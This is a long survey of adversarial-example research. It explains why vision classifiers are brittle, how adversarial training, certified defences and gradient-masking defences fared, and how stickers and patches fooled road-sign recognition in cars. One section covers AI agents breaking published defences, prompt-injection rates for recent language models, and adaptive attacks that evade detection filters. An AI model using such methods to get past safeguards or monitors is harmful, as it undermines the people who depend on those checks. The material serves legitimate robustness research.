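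In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that the perturbations weren't needed. He trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and ran it on the 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it got wrong, labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these got 49.7% of ordinary test pictures right. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the new network partly copies the first one. In another test, he used a network that read handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels could then read 91% of real digits.

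Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that this kind of copying supports their argument. A half-trained network may label a horse a "frog" because the horse is standing on green grass. A second network trained on that mistake learns that green means frog, which is a useful if unreliable clue. In their view, a network can pass on a useful clue through its mistakes only if it was using that clue itself.

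In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) found attacks that this reasoning doesn't cover. He changed projected gradient descent so that each step pushed one network towards the wrong answer while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. The resulting pictures fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but carried over to a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. This time the new network got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right and mostly learned the false labels, as one would expect. These perturbations contained nothing useful and exploited accidents in a single network.

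Nakkiran also built a task with no subtle patterns to find. The pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could have classified the pictures correctly despite changes of 0.9 on a scale of −1 to 1. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01, while a network whose training was stopped early was robust. Overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training examples, can therefore cause this weakness even when there are no subtle patterns in the data.

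Engstrom and colleagues agreed that both kinds of attack exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that removing the accidents will not be enough. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raised a further doubt. If the hidden patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and the paper concluded that it cannot.

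### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, developed a way to separate the two kinds. They attacked one network and showed the altered pictures to four others of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If the four hardly changed their answers, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the first network. If they treated the picture as belonging to a different category, the attack had probably altered a shared feature.

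On CIFAR-10, with a limit of one brightness step out of 255, about 64% of the successful attacks hardly affected the other four networks. The share was 14.5% at five steps and 0.2% at eight, the limit researchers use most often. Accidents therefore account for most of the successful attacks at one step and almost none at eight. The line between accidents and other attacks isn't sharp. The method also assumes that networks trained alike end up with similar decision boundaries, which may not hold for every design.

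The accidents are also fragile. When the team flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured pictures made to exploit them, 86% went back to the correct label. Standard attacks, made with a larger limit of 16 steps, kept the wrong label 95% of the time. A camera in the field constantly changes its view, so an attacker outside the laboratory would probably have to rely on shared features. Training that removes only the accidents would do little to stop such an attacker. One such method, which searches for weights that still work when slightly disturbed, made accidents much rarer in these tests but left the shared features as easy to alter as before.

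### Too many features in too little space

Recent work tries to explain this brittleness by how networks represent features. A layer represents a picture as a fixed-length list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Features stay independent only if their directions are at right angles, and a list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 such directions. ResNet-18, a common image network, uses a list of that length to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet categories. Networks fit in the extra features by letting directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This normally does little harm because few features are active in any one picture. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their overlaps all raise the score of the same category.

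If seven categories are spread evenly around a two-dimensional space, neighbouring directions are about 51 degrees apart, so raising one category by 1 also raises each of its neighbours by 0.62. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with similarly tight spaces and predicted the best attack from the overlaps. Projected gradient descent, which doesn't use that calculation, found almost the same perturbations. Their similarity to the prediction was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, while random perturbations scored 0.

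In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied how much features overlapped, which is called superposition, in small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 numbers. More overlap generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. They also found indirect signs of reduced overlap in attack-resistant versions of ResNet-18. But nobody can yet directly adjust the overlap in a full-sized network, so they could not test whether it causes the weakness there. Despite the title, they say superposition may be only one cause. Stevinson and colleagues likewise present it as an addition to earlier explanations.

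Superposition is compatible with the findings of Ilyas and colleagues. A perturbation that looks like noise may be a mixture of many useful features, each too faint to see. A new network trained on enough of these mixtures could learn the features.

### Geometry in high dimensions

Another group of explanations attributes this sensitivity to the input's large number of dimensions. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and others studied an artificial task in which a classifier must determine which of two 500-dimensional spheres a point lies on, one of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3 around it. One network made no mistakes on 10 million random points, but the researchers still found points on the spheres that it misclassified.

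"Adversarial Spheres" examines classifiers that tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It proves that even very rare mistakes lie close to most points on a sphere with so many dimensions. If a classifier gets one point in a thousand wrong on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest mistake is at most about 0.14. Cutting the errors to one in a million raises this limit only to about 0.21, still less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. Greater accuracy therefore gives little protection until it is almost perfect.

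*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford and others, 2019) uses a similar calculation to argue that attacks and ordinary errors are connected. Suppose that random noise makes a classifier misread a certain CIFAR-10 picture 1% of the time, and that the decision boundary nearby is roughly flat. The boundary must then be about 2.3 times as far from the picture as the noise typically moves a single pixel value. But the noise acts on all 3,072 values at once, so it moves the whole picture about 55 times that single-value distance, mostly in harmless directions. The nearest misread picture is therefore about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is. A vision system that occasionally fails on grainy images will almost certainly fail under a much smaller change computed to fool it, so ordinary errors and vulnerability to attack may partly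 be the same defect.

Geometry can't be the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues point out that several teams have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets, which would be impossible if geometry made the weakness unavoidable. They add that linking attacks to errors on noisy inputs doesn't explain why those errors occur. The proof also doesn't apply directly to real photographs, because they aren't spread evenly over a sphere.

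### Texture, background and human vision

Some of the clues that classifiers rely on are visible to people. Geirhos and others (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People identified the object by its shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose the texture in 78% of the cases where it named either object. Backgrounds can also mislead classifiers. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the classifier may learn to use grass as a clue and miss a cow on a beach.

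Networks can also use detail that people overlook. Yin and others (2019) filtered photographs so heavily that only the finest detail remained and the pictures looked plain grey. A network trained on these filtered pictures still assigned about half of the ImageNet test pictures to the correct category out of 1,000.

Reliance on texture and background explains failures that happen without an attacker better than it explains attacks that people can't see, since a texture such as an elephant's skin is easy to see. But Ilyas and colleagues point out that training rewards any clue that works on the training pictures, and both kinds of failure follow from this. Such a clue can fail because an attacker reverses it or because the surroundings change.

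Larger models have become more like people in this respect. In 2023 Google researchers reported that an image model with 22 billion weights, far more than ResNet-50 has, went by shape in 87% of such conflicts. It also had a different design and had been trained on vastly more pictures, so size may not be the only reason. A preference for shapes does not make a model safe from attack. The commercial models that described an altered panda as a dog in 2026 were much more capable than the networks of 2018.

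Small perturbations can mislead people too, to some extent. In 2018 Elsayed and others computed perturbations that fooled many vision models at once and showed the altered pictures to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers made more mistakes than with unaltered pictures, and their mistakes tended towards the category the perturbation was meant to suggest. In 2023 Veerabadran and others removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture, one pushed towards "cat" and the other towards something else, and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither copy looked like a cat, but people picked the one pushed towards "cat" more often than they would have by chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

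These effects are slight. A small preference in a forced choice is much weaker than confidently calling a panda a dog, and someone with time to look would still name the object correctly. But the effects count against the idea that all perturbations are accidents of particular networks, because an accident of one network should not affect human perception.

### Why attacks carry over to other models

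Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. In their tests, when a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A less linear, template-based network gave the same answer as the deep network in only 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. This suggests that linear behaviour helps attacks transfer between models, but doesn't explain what the networks have in common.

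Shared features explain why adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made to fool one network also fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on mislabelled pictures made with one ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. Nakkiran's attacks fit this pattern, because the perturbations that taught a new network nothing useful also failed to transfer. Stevinson and colleagues add a possible mechanism. In their artificial networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks came to arrange their features in the same way, and that arrangement depended on which inputs tended to occur together in the training data. The geometric arguments show only that each classifier makes mistakes on nearby inputs, not why two classifiers should make the same mistakes.

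This evidence suggests that keeping a model secret offers partial protection. An attacker who trains a stand-in model on similar pictures will probably get many of the same features. But in Nakkiran's tests, the standard attack produced the intended wrong answer in only 52.1% of attempts on a second network with the same design and training pictures. A military system trained on secret radar images would presumably share less with an enemy's stand-in.

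### What would decide between the accounts

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and how much each contributes may differ between systems. If accidents of training were the main cause, attacks at the usual limits should become rarer as developers train on more data and overfit less, and the remaining attacks should rarely transfer. The measurements by Crawford and colleagues are evidence against this, but they come from modest networks and small images. Repeating them on the large models now in use would show whether the findings hold for those models too.

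The decisive experiment for superposition would change how much features overlap in a full-sized network while keeping its training data and accuracy the same. If the network then became much harder to fool, overlap would be a cause of its vulnerability, and engineers would have something specific to change. Testing the linear account requires a similar comparison between networks that differ only in how linear they are.

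If classifiers are brittle mainly because they rely on useful features that people cannot see, a classifier that stops using those features should lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures, unless it finds visible clues that work equally well. People seem to recognize everyday objects mostly from visible clues, which suggests that a classifier could too. This is less certain for an object that appears as a few blurred pixels in a radar image, where faint patterns may be most of the available information.

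## Whether the weakness can be removed

Adversarial training, which means attacking a classifier while it is learning, is the most direct way to stop it relying on patterns that an attacker can reverse. It has the best record of any defence so far and makes classifiers much harder to fool with small perturbations. But even the best classifiers trained this way misread many attacked pictures, and they usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than classifiers trained without attacks.

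### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues proposed looking for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture:

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here w stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the δ that maximizes the loss, and the trainer solves the outer problem by choosing the weights that minimize that maximum loss.

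Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training procedure approximates the solution with projected gradient descent. For each batch, it alters the pictures to raise the loss under the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. A fixed stock of altered pictures would work less well, because it would contain only changes that fooled an earlier version of the network.

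In the earlier example of ears and fur, an attacker could reverse a cat's fur pattern but hardly change its ears. The fur pattern on altered cats therefore points to "dog" during adversarial training, and the network learns to ignore it. The network then also loses whatever help the fur pattern gave on unaltered pictures.

Trainers using this method usually attack each picture in ten steps, so a training step takes nine times as much computation as a normal one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Mądry and colleagues found that the network also has to be much larger, because a boundary that stays far enough from every picture is more complicated than one that only separates the categories. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of the test pictures correctly under their strongest attack,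 which could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255.

### Defences that only looked sound

Other researchers reported much better results with much less computation, but most of those results turned out to be wrong. The first famous case was defensive distillation, which Papernot and others introduced in 2015. They trained one network, then trained a second to reproduce the first one's percentages. In both rounds, they divided the network's scores by a large number, called the temperature, before converting them into percentages. In one test, this reduced an attack's success rate from about 95% to less than 0.5%.

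After training, the network stopped dividing its scores by the temperature. If the temperature had been 100, a network that had learned to give the right category a lead of 5 after the division now gave it a lead of 500. The runner-up's share is then e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss also becomes zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to take. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner used the raw scores instead of the percentages, and their attack fooled the distilled networks every time. The defence had hidden the direction to the decision boundary, but the boundary was still close to the pictures.

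The same thing happened on a larger scale two years later. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. They broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's inventors had set for the attacker. The attacks reduced five of the seven to an accuracy of 5% or less.

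Some of the seven defences cleaned up the picture before classifying it. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Raising a value from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, because both round to 0.5, so the gradient is zero. But because rounding hardly changes the picture, the attacker can keep the rounding when running the classifier and ignore it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps.

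Other defences randomly changed the picture, for example by resizing it, so that a gradient computed for one random change was wrong for the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random changes. A third group passed the picture through a long chain of repeated calculations, which makes the gradient shrink towards zero or grow out of control. An attacker can avoid the chain by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables.

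The inventors of these defences had tested them, often with projected gradient descent. They took the failure of an attack as evidence that the classifier was robust, when the attack had only missed the inputs that would fool it. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Running only the standard attacks doesn't test a defence against attackers who know how it works.

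Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of this mistake. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since they could replace the whole picture, so any failure means the attack is faulty. The other four signs are that raising the limit doesn't help the attacker, one big step works better than many small ones, an attacker without access to the model does better than one with it, and random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses. Many researchers then began to treat defences that showed none of these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every way of hiding a gradient, so passing it is only weak evidence that a defence is sound.

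Two of the nine defences didn't hide the gradient, and both were forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under the new attacks, so its original claim stood.

### The best results so far

These failures created a demand for a common test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It bars some kinds of defence that a fixed test would not measure reliably. In late 2020 its CIFAR-10 list included an undefended network that got 94.78% of ordinary pictures right but 0.00% of pictures altered by attacks with a limit of 8/255. On the attacked pictures, four of the defended networks scored below 2%. The network by Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, close to what they had reported three years earlier, and the leader scored 65.87%.

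Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the top results as of July 2026:

| Dataset | Limit on each value | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three models date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer entries. One likely reason is that many researchers have moved on to language models. Robustness has improved a lot since 2017, but on the easiest dataset, an attacker with full knowledge of the best model can still make it misread about a quarter of the pictures.

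Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate the same network would have been without the defence, so Bunzel looked this up for 186 of them. Where he could find a figure for the same design, adversarial training had lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100. A typical undefended network of these designs misclassifies about 4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so losing 7.9 points roughly triples its mistakes. Anyone who thinks ordinary errors do most of the harm has a good reason to reject adversarial training, because it adds mistakes every day to guard against an attack that may never come. The loss also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which robust training removes useful clues.

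Protection also fades quickly as the limit rises. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network given standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under attack of 47% at a limit of 8 steps, 33% at 12, 22% at 16 and 11% at 32. Random guessing would give 10%.

More computing might help, since larger networks and more training pictures have produced much of the progress so far. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with network size and the amount of training data. Using 300 million artificial pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, they reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. They predict that this accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of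 the best chips then available. More chips alone would therefore not be enough, though better training methods could greatly reduce the computing needed.

The team also showed the altered pictures to people in a small study, and estimated that people would label only about 90% of them correctly. In the other 10%, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. These aren't adversarial examples by the usual definition, which requires the true label to stay the same. The best network's 75% should therefore be compared with about 90%, which makes the remaining gap smaller than the leaderboard suggests. Some of the collapse at higher limits may also come from pictures that a person would misread.

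### AI systems that attack defences

A leaderboard that runs fixed attacks can miss a weakness that only a tailored attack would find. Tailoring an attack takes an expert days or weeks, which is one reason so many defences went unchallenged for so long. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real published defences and Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. Several AI agents together broke 37%.

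To build the test, the researchers searched almost all the papers posted over ten years to the main public archive for computing research. They found 211 suitably varied defences with public code, but most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 working versions from 46 papers. The AI agent received the code and 1,000 pictures. It succeeded if it could alter the pictures, within the usual limits, so that the defended model's accuracy fell below half its normal level. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence for the models in an early version of the study.

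The agents did far better on 24 defences that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of these and Opus 4 broke 79%, although the two models were far apart on real code. Carlini and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 broke 11 of the 51 real defences. In 20 of its 40 failures it never got the defence running in a form it could attack, and in another nine it couldn't obtain a gradient. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library. Many of the defences may therefore have survived because their code was messy or outdated, which would not stop a patient human expert for long. The researchers counted more than thirty published defences that experts had already shown to be ineffective.

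The published scores stop at Opus 4, a model from 2025, and AI has since become much better at related work. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents searched for new ways to attack language models whose weights they could see. Their attacks beat all of the more than thirty existing methods in the comparison, although the agents mostly recombined known ideas. In *ExploitGym* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 ordinary software flaws into working attacks, with two hours for each and the standard protections switched off. That requires persistence with unfamiliar code, which the earlier agents lacked. The 30% is therefore probably well below what an attacker could achieve today. But defenders could use the same agents to find holes in a defence before anyone relies on it.

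### Guarantees

One way out of the contest is to prove that no attack of a given size can work, whoever designs it. This is certified robustness. The most widely used method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee. It works with any classifier:

1. Add random noise to every value in the picture, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
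2. Let the classifier label the noisy picture.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh noise.
4. Answer with the label that came up most often.

If the winning label has a share of at least p, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. R measures the overall length of the perturbation, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33. With σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

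Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the classifier that would be easiest to fool. Suppose that 99% of the noisy copies are classified as "tank". Of all the classifiers that could produce that share, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's path. Since 1% of the copies fall on the far side, this boundary is 2.33σ from the picture. If an attacker moves the picture towards the boundary by less than that distance, more than half of the noisy copies are still on the "tank" side, so "tank" wins the vote. Every other classifier with the same share is at least as safe. Ford and others used nearly the same calculation to explain why attacks succeed.

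A guaranteed radius of 1.16 covers only small changes to a picture. A standard ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only 1.16/√150,528, or 0.003, within that radius. That is about three quarters of a single brightness step. The leaderboard's ImageNet attacks may move every value by four steps, for a total length of about 6, which is five times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee also covers larger changes to fewer values, such as changing 100 values by 25 steps each, which has a length of about 1. But a sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each value by half the brightness range produces a change of length 43, far outside the guarantee.

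Accuracy is another problem, because the classifier recognises pictures less well through heavy noise than it does clean ones. On ImageNet, the method by Cohen and colleagues gave a correct answer with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures. The share fell to 37% for a radius of 1 and 12% for a radius of 3. More noise gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, which fell from 67% with the least noise to 44% with the most.

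The guarantee also takes time to compute. The team used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. A car driving through a town would travel more than a kilometre in that time. There was still up to a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large, because the share p is an estimate. With 100 copies the classifier answers in 0.15 seconds but gives no radius. It also abstains when the vote is close, so an attacker who can't force a wrong answer may still be able to make it abstain.

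Later methods are faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the repeated sampling with a formula and reports higher certified accuracy in about a tenth of the time. Another approach, which uses no random noise, is to build a network whose score can't change by more than K times the length of the perturbation. If the score is 0.8 above the boundary and K is 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.8 can change the answer.

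Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input gives a value for K, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a K of 1,024, although no real picture may ever be stretched that much. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps K at 1 by building the network mainly from operations that rotate or shift the data and so preserve lengths. Earlier networks of this type had stayed small because they stopped improving as they grew. LipNeXt kept improving at one to two billion weights, and it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to eight percentage points at a radius of 1. This is good evidence that guarantees can benefit from scale, but the radius is still about 1.

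### The case for pessimism and the best reply

Rando and colleagues think another decade of research may bring no meaningful progress. Carlini, one of the four, had also helped to break many of the defences described above. The four start their argument with the original problem of small perturbations to pictures. It should have been easy, because everyone agrees on what counts as a wrong answer, the attacker has to respect a fixed limit, and researchers can use the gradient to find strong attacks, but it remains largely unsolved.

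Defences are harder to test for language models than for image classifiers. Harmful answers have no formal definition, and the attacker can type anything. The most effective attacks often come from people, because a program can't adjust words by tiny amounts as it can pixels. Without a reliable way to find the strongest attack, nobody can measure how good a defence is. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but a defence that used the same judge to filter its answers would get a perfect score. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so one team can't always check another's results.

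The best reply is that the newest models have become much harder to attack. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on one test, Claude Opus 5 followed the hidden instructions in 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, did so in 0.5% and 5.5%. Progress is uneven, as the best model from another company followed them within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases.

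*AgentDyn* (2026) tested attacks written to suit each situation on three slightly older models. The attacks succeeded between 2.1% and 5.6% of the time, and the paper concluded that attacks now lag behind defences. That would reverse what happened with images. It could also repeat the mistake of 2018, when defences looked strong only as long as the attacks on them were weak. Agents like those in *Claudini* may soon settle the question.

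Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they distinguish the average case from the worst case. An attack success rate of 0.2% is excellent if a successful attack only wastes an afternoon, but attackers who hide instructions where agents will read them a million times would succeed 2,000 times at that rate. That rate is even less reassuring for a weapon, because an enemy can practise on a substitute system, find an attack that works, and save it for when it matters.

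The other hope is detection, where a separate program flags suspicious inputs that the main model can't resist. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten such detectors for pictures, because an attacker who knows about the detector can design a perturbation that fools both programs at once. *AutoDojo* (2026) found a smaller effect with language models. When a filter called PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time and attacks adapted to the filter succeeded 14.8% of the time. The model completed 46.7% of its ordinary tasks without the filter, 25.0% with it, and only 1.7% with a stricter one. Another defence, ROPE, largely withstood the adapted attacks without a large loss of usefulness. It will be the first strong example for optimists if it still works after attackers have had years to study it.

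### What would count as a solution

Eckersley wanted militaries to wait for a solution. To solve the problem for small perturbations, a model would have to classify attacked CIFAR-10 pictures about as accurately as people do. That means roughly 90% on the present test, or nearly 100% if researchers first remove the pictures whose labels no longer fit. The model would also have to match an undefended model's accuracy on ordinary pictures, and meet both standards on full-size photographs.

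A defence for classifiers would also have to stay unbroken. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compares the field with encryption. He says the standard cipher AES is "basically perfect", while researchers in his own field still publish defences "that are broken by undergrads". People trust AES because skilled attackers who know exactly how it works have spent years failing to break it. A defence for classifiers would need a similar record against experts and AI agents with full access to it. A certificate could replace that record, but only for perturbations inside the guaranteed radius, and today's radii are far too small to cover a sticker.

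The protection would also have to cover more than one kind of change. A model trained to resist faint changes to every pixel may resist other changes poorly, as Athalye and colleagues note. MultiRobustBench therefore tests CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack, including warped shapes and altered colours, at 20 strengths each. Rando and colleagues say that resisting small changes is necessary for real security but not sufficient, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small.

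## Whether attacks work on cars on the road

An attacker on the road can only alter objects in front of a car's camera, such as road signs, which the camera records from changing distances and angles and in varying light. In 2016 Kurakin and others printed altered pictures, photographed them with a phone held almost square to the page, and found that the photographs could still fool a classifier. Such pictures often failed to fool classifiers when photographed from other angles.

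### Patterns that survive the camera

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) found a way round this. Their method computes one pattern that works on average across many simulated views of an object:

maximise over x′ the average over t of [ log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the object's original colouring and x′ is the altered one. Each t is a random view with its own distance, angle, lighting and camera noise, and t(x′) is the picture a camera would take in that view. P is the probability the classifier assigns to y′, the label the attacker wants, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original in the same view. A larger λ makes the pattern less conspicuous but less effective.

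For solid objects, the team's program used 40 views at each step. It calculated how to recolour the surface to raise the target's score in each view, averaged the results and adjusted the colours slightly. A pattern that depends on one exact alignment of pixels adds little to the average score because it fails in most of the other views. A wider range of views generally requires a more visible pattern.

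The team printed a plastic turtle in the computed colours and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. A standard ImageNet classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of the photographs, a target the team had picked at random. It gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. It also labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs, after the team had coloured the ball to produce that label. The classifier recognised ordinary printed copies of both objects every time.

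In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) didn't try to hide the change. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern, placed on or near an object, that someone has computed to mislead a vision system. The team computed theirs to work on average across different backgrounds as well as positions, sizes and rotations, so that one sticker would work in almost any scene. A classifier was 97% confident that a photograph of a table showed a banana, but 99% confident that it showed a toaster once the sticker was on the table. They think this works because a classifier must give the whole picture one label, and the patch stands out more to the classifier than any real object does. On a phone app whose model they hadn't used to compute the patch, it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

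The best-known attack on a road sign also dates from 2017. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed a pattern to fool a classifier on average across real photographs of a stop sign as well as simulated views. They confined the pattern to a few patches that would pass for graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. The penalty for a colour is the product of its distances from all the printable colours. If a printer could make only black (0) and white (1), the penalty would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a mid-grey of 0.5 and zero for pure black.

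The team put the resulting black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it with a phone while driving towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the frames they tested. But they had built the classifier themselves, knew everything about it, and had cropped every frame to the sign by hand.

A car needs a detector to find a sign before it can read it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the same videos, and both found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The box that a detector draws around an object never fits exactly, so the stickers keep appearing in slightly different places within it. Lu and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that anyone could make a sign that fooled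 a detector. By December, however, both Eykholt's team and Lu's had made one.

### Four cars on a rooftop

All these experiments used models that researchers had built or could download. Carmakers keep theirs secret, so an attacker has to rely on transfer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well that works on four recent cars from leading US brands, which they had borrowed or rented. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without saying which one they hadn't tested.

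Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that had already hidden real signs from detectors they had not been designed against. One was a later version of the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, and the other two came from Zhao and colleagues in 2019 and Jia and colleagues in 2022. None of the inventors had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and computed each pattern on two freely available detectors. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both, which made five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, this gave 30 combinations.

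The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The team drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph and counted the attack as a success if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have. The dashboards were right every time with ordinary signs.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar detectors in the original work | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
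| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and others | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and others | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful combinations each worked in all three runs, and both made the same car miss a stop sign. Laboratory scores were a poor guide to which attacks would fool a car. The stickers by Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest score but fooled this car every time. The attack by Jia and others scored higher and had fooled a commercial car in the original study, but it failed in all 30 of its runs.

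The results suggest that stickers on a stop sign are unlikely to hide it from most passing cars. An attack on one popular model is more plausible. The 6.67% success rate is for an attacker who picks a car, a sign and a pattern at random, but a real attacker could rent the car they wanted to fool, as the researchers did, and try patterns until one worked. Two of the six patterns worked on a stop sign against the vulnerable car, and other cars of that model probably run the same software.

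Three runs per combination is also very few. A pattern that works one time in three would fail all three runs about 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that each approach to the sign already gave the car several chances to misread it, and that the light would have changed during a much longer test.

### Why a stored sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object in memory for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

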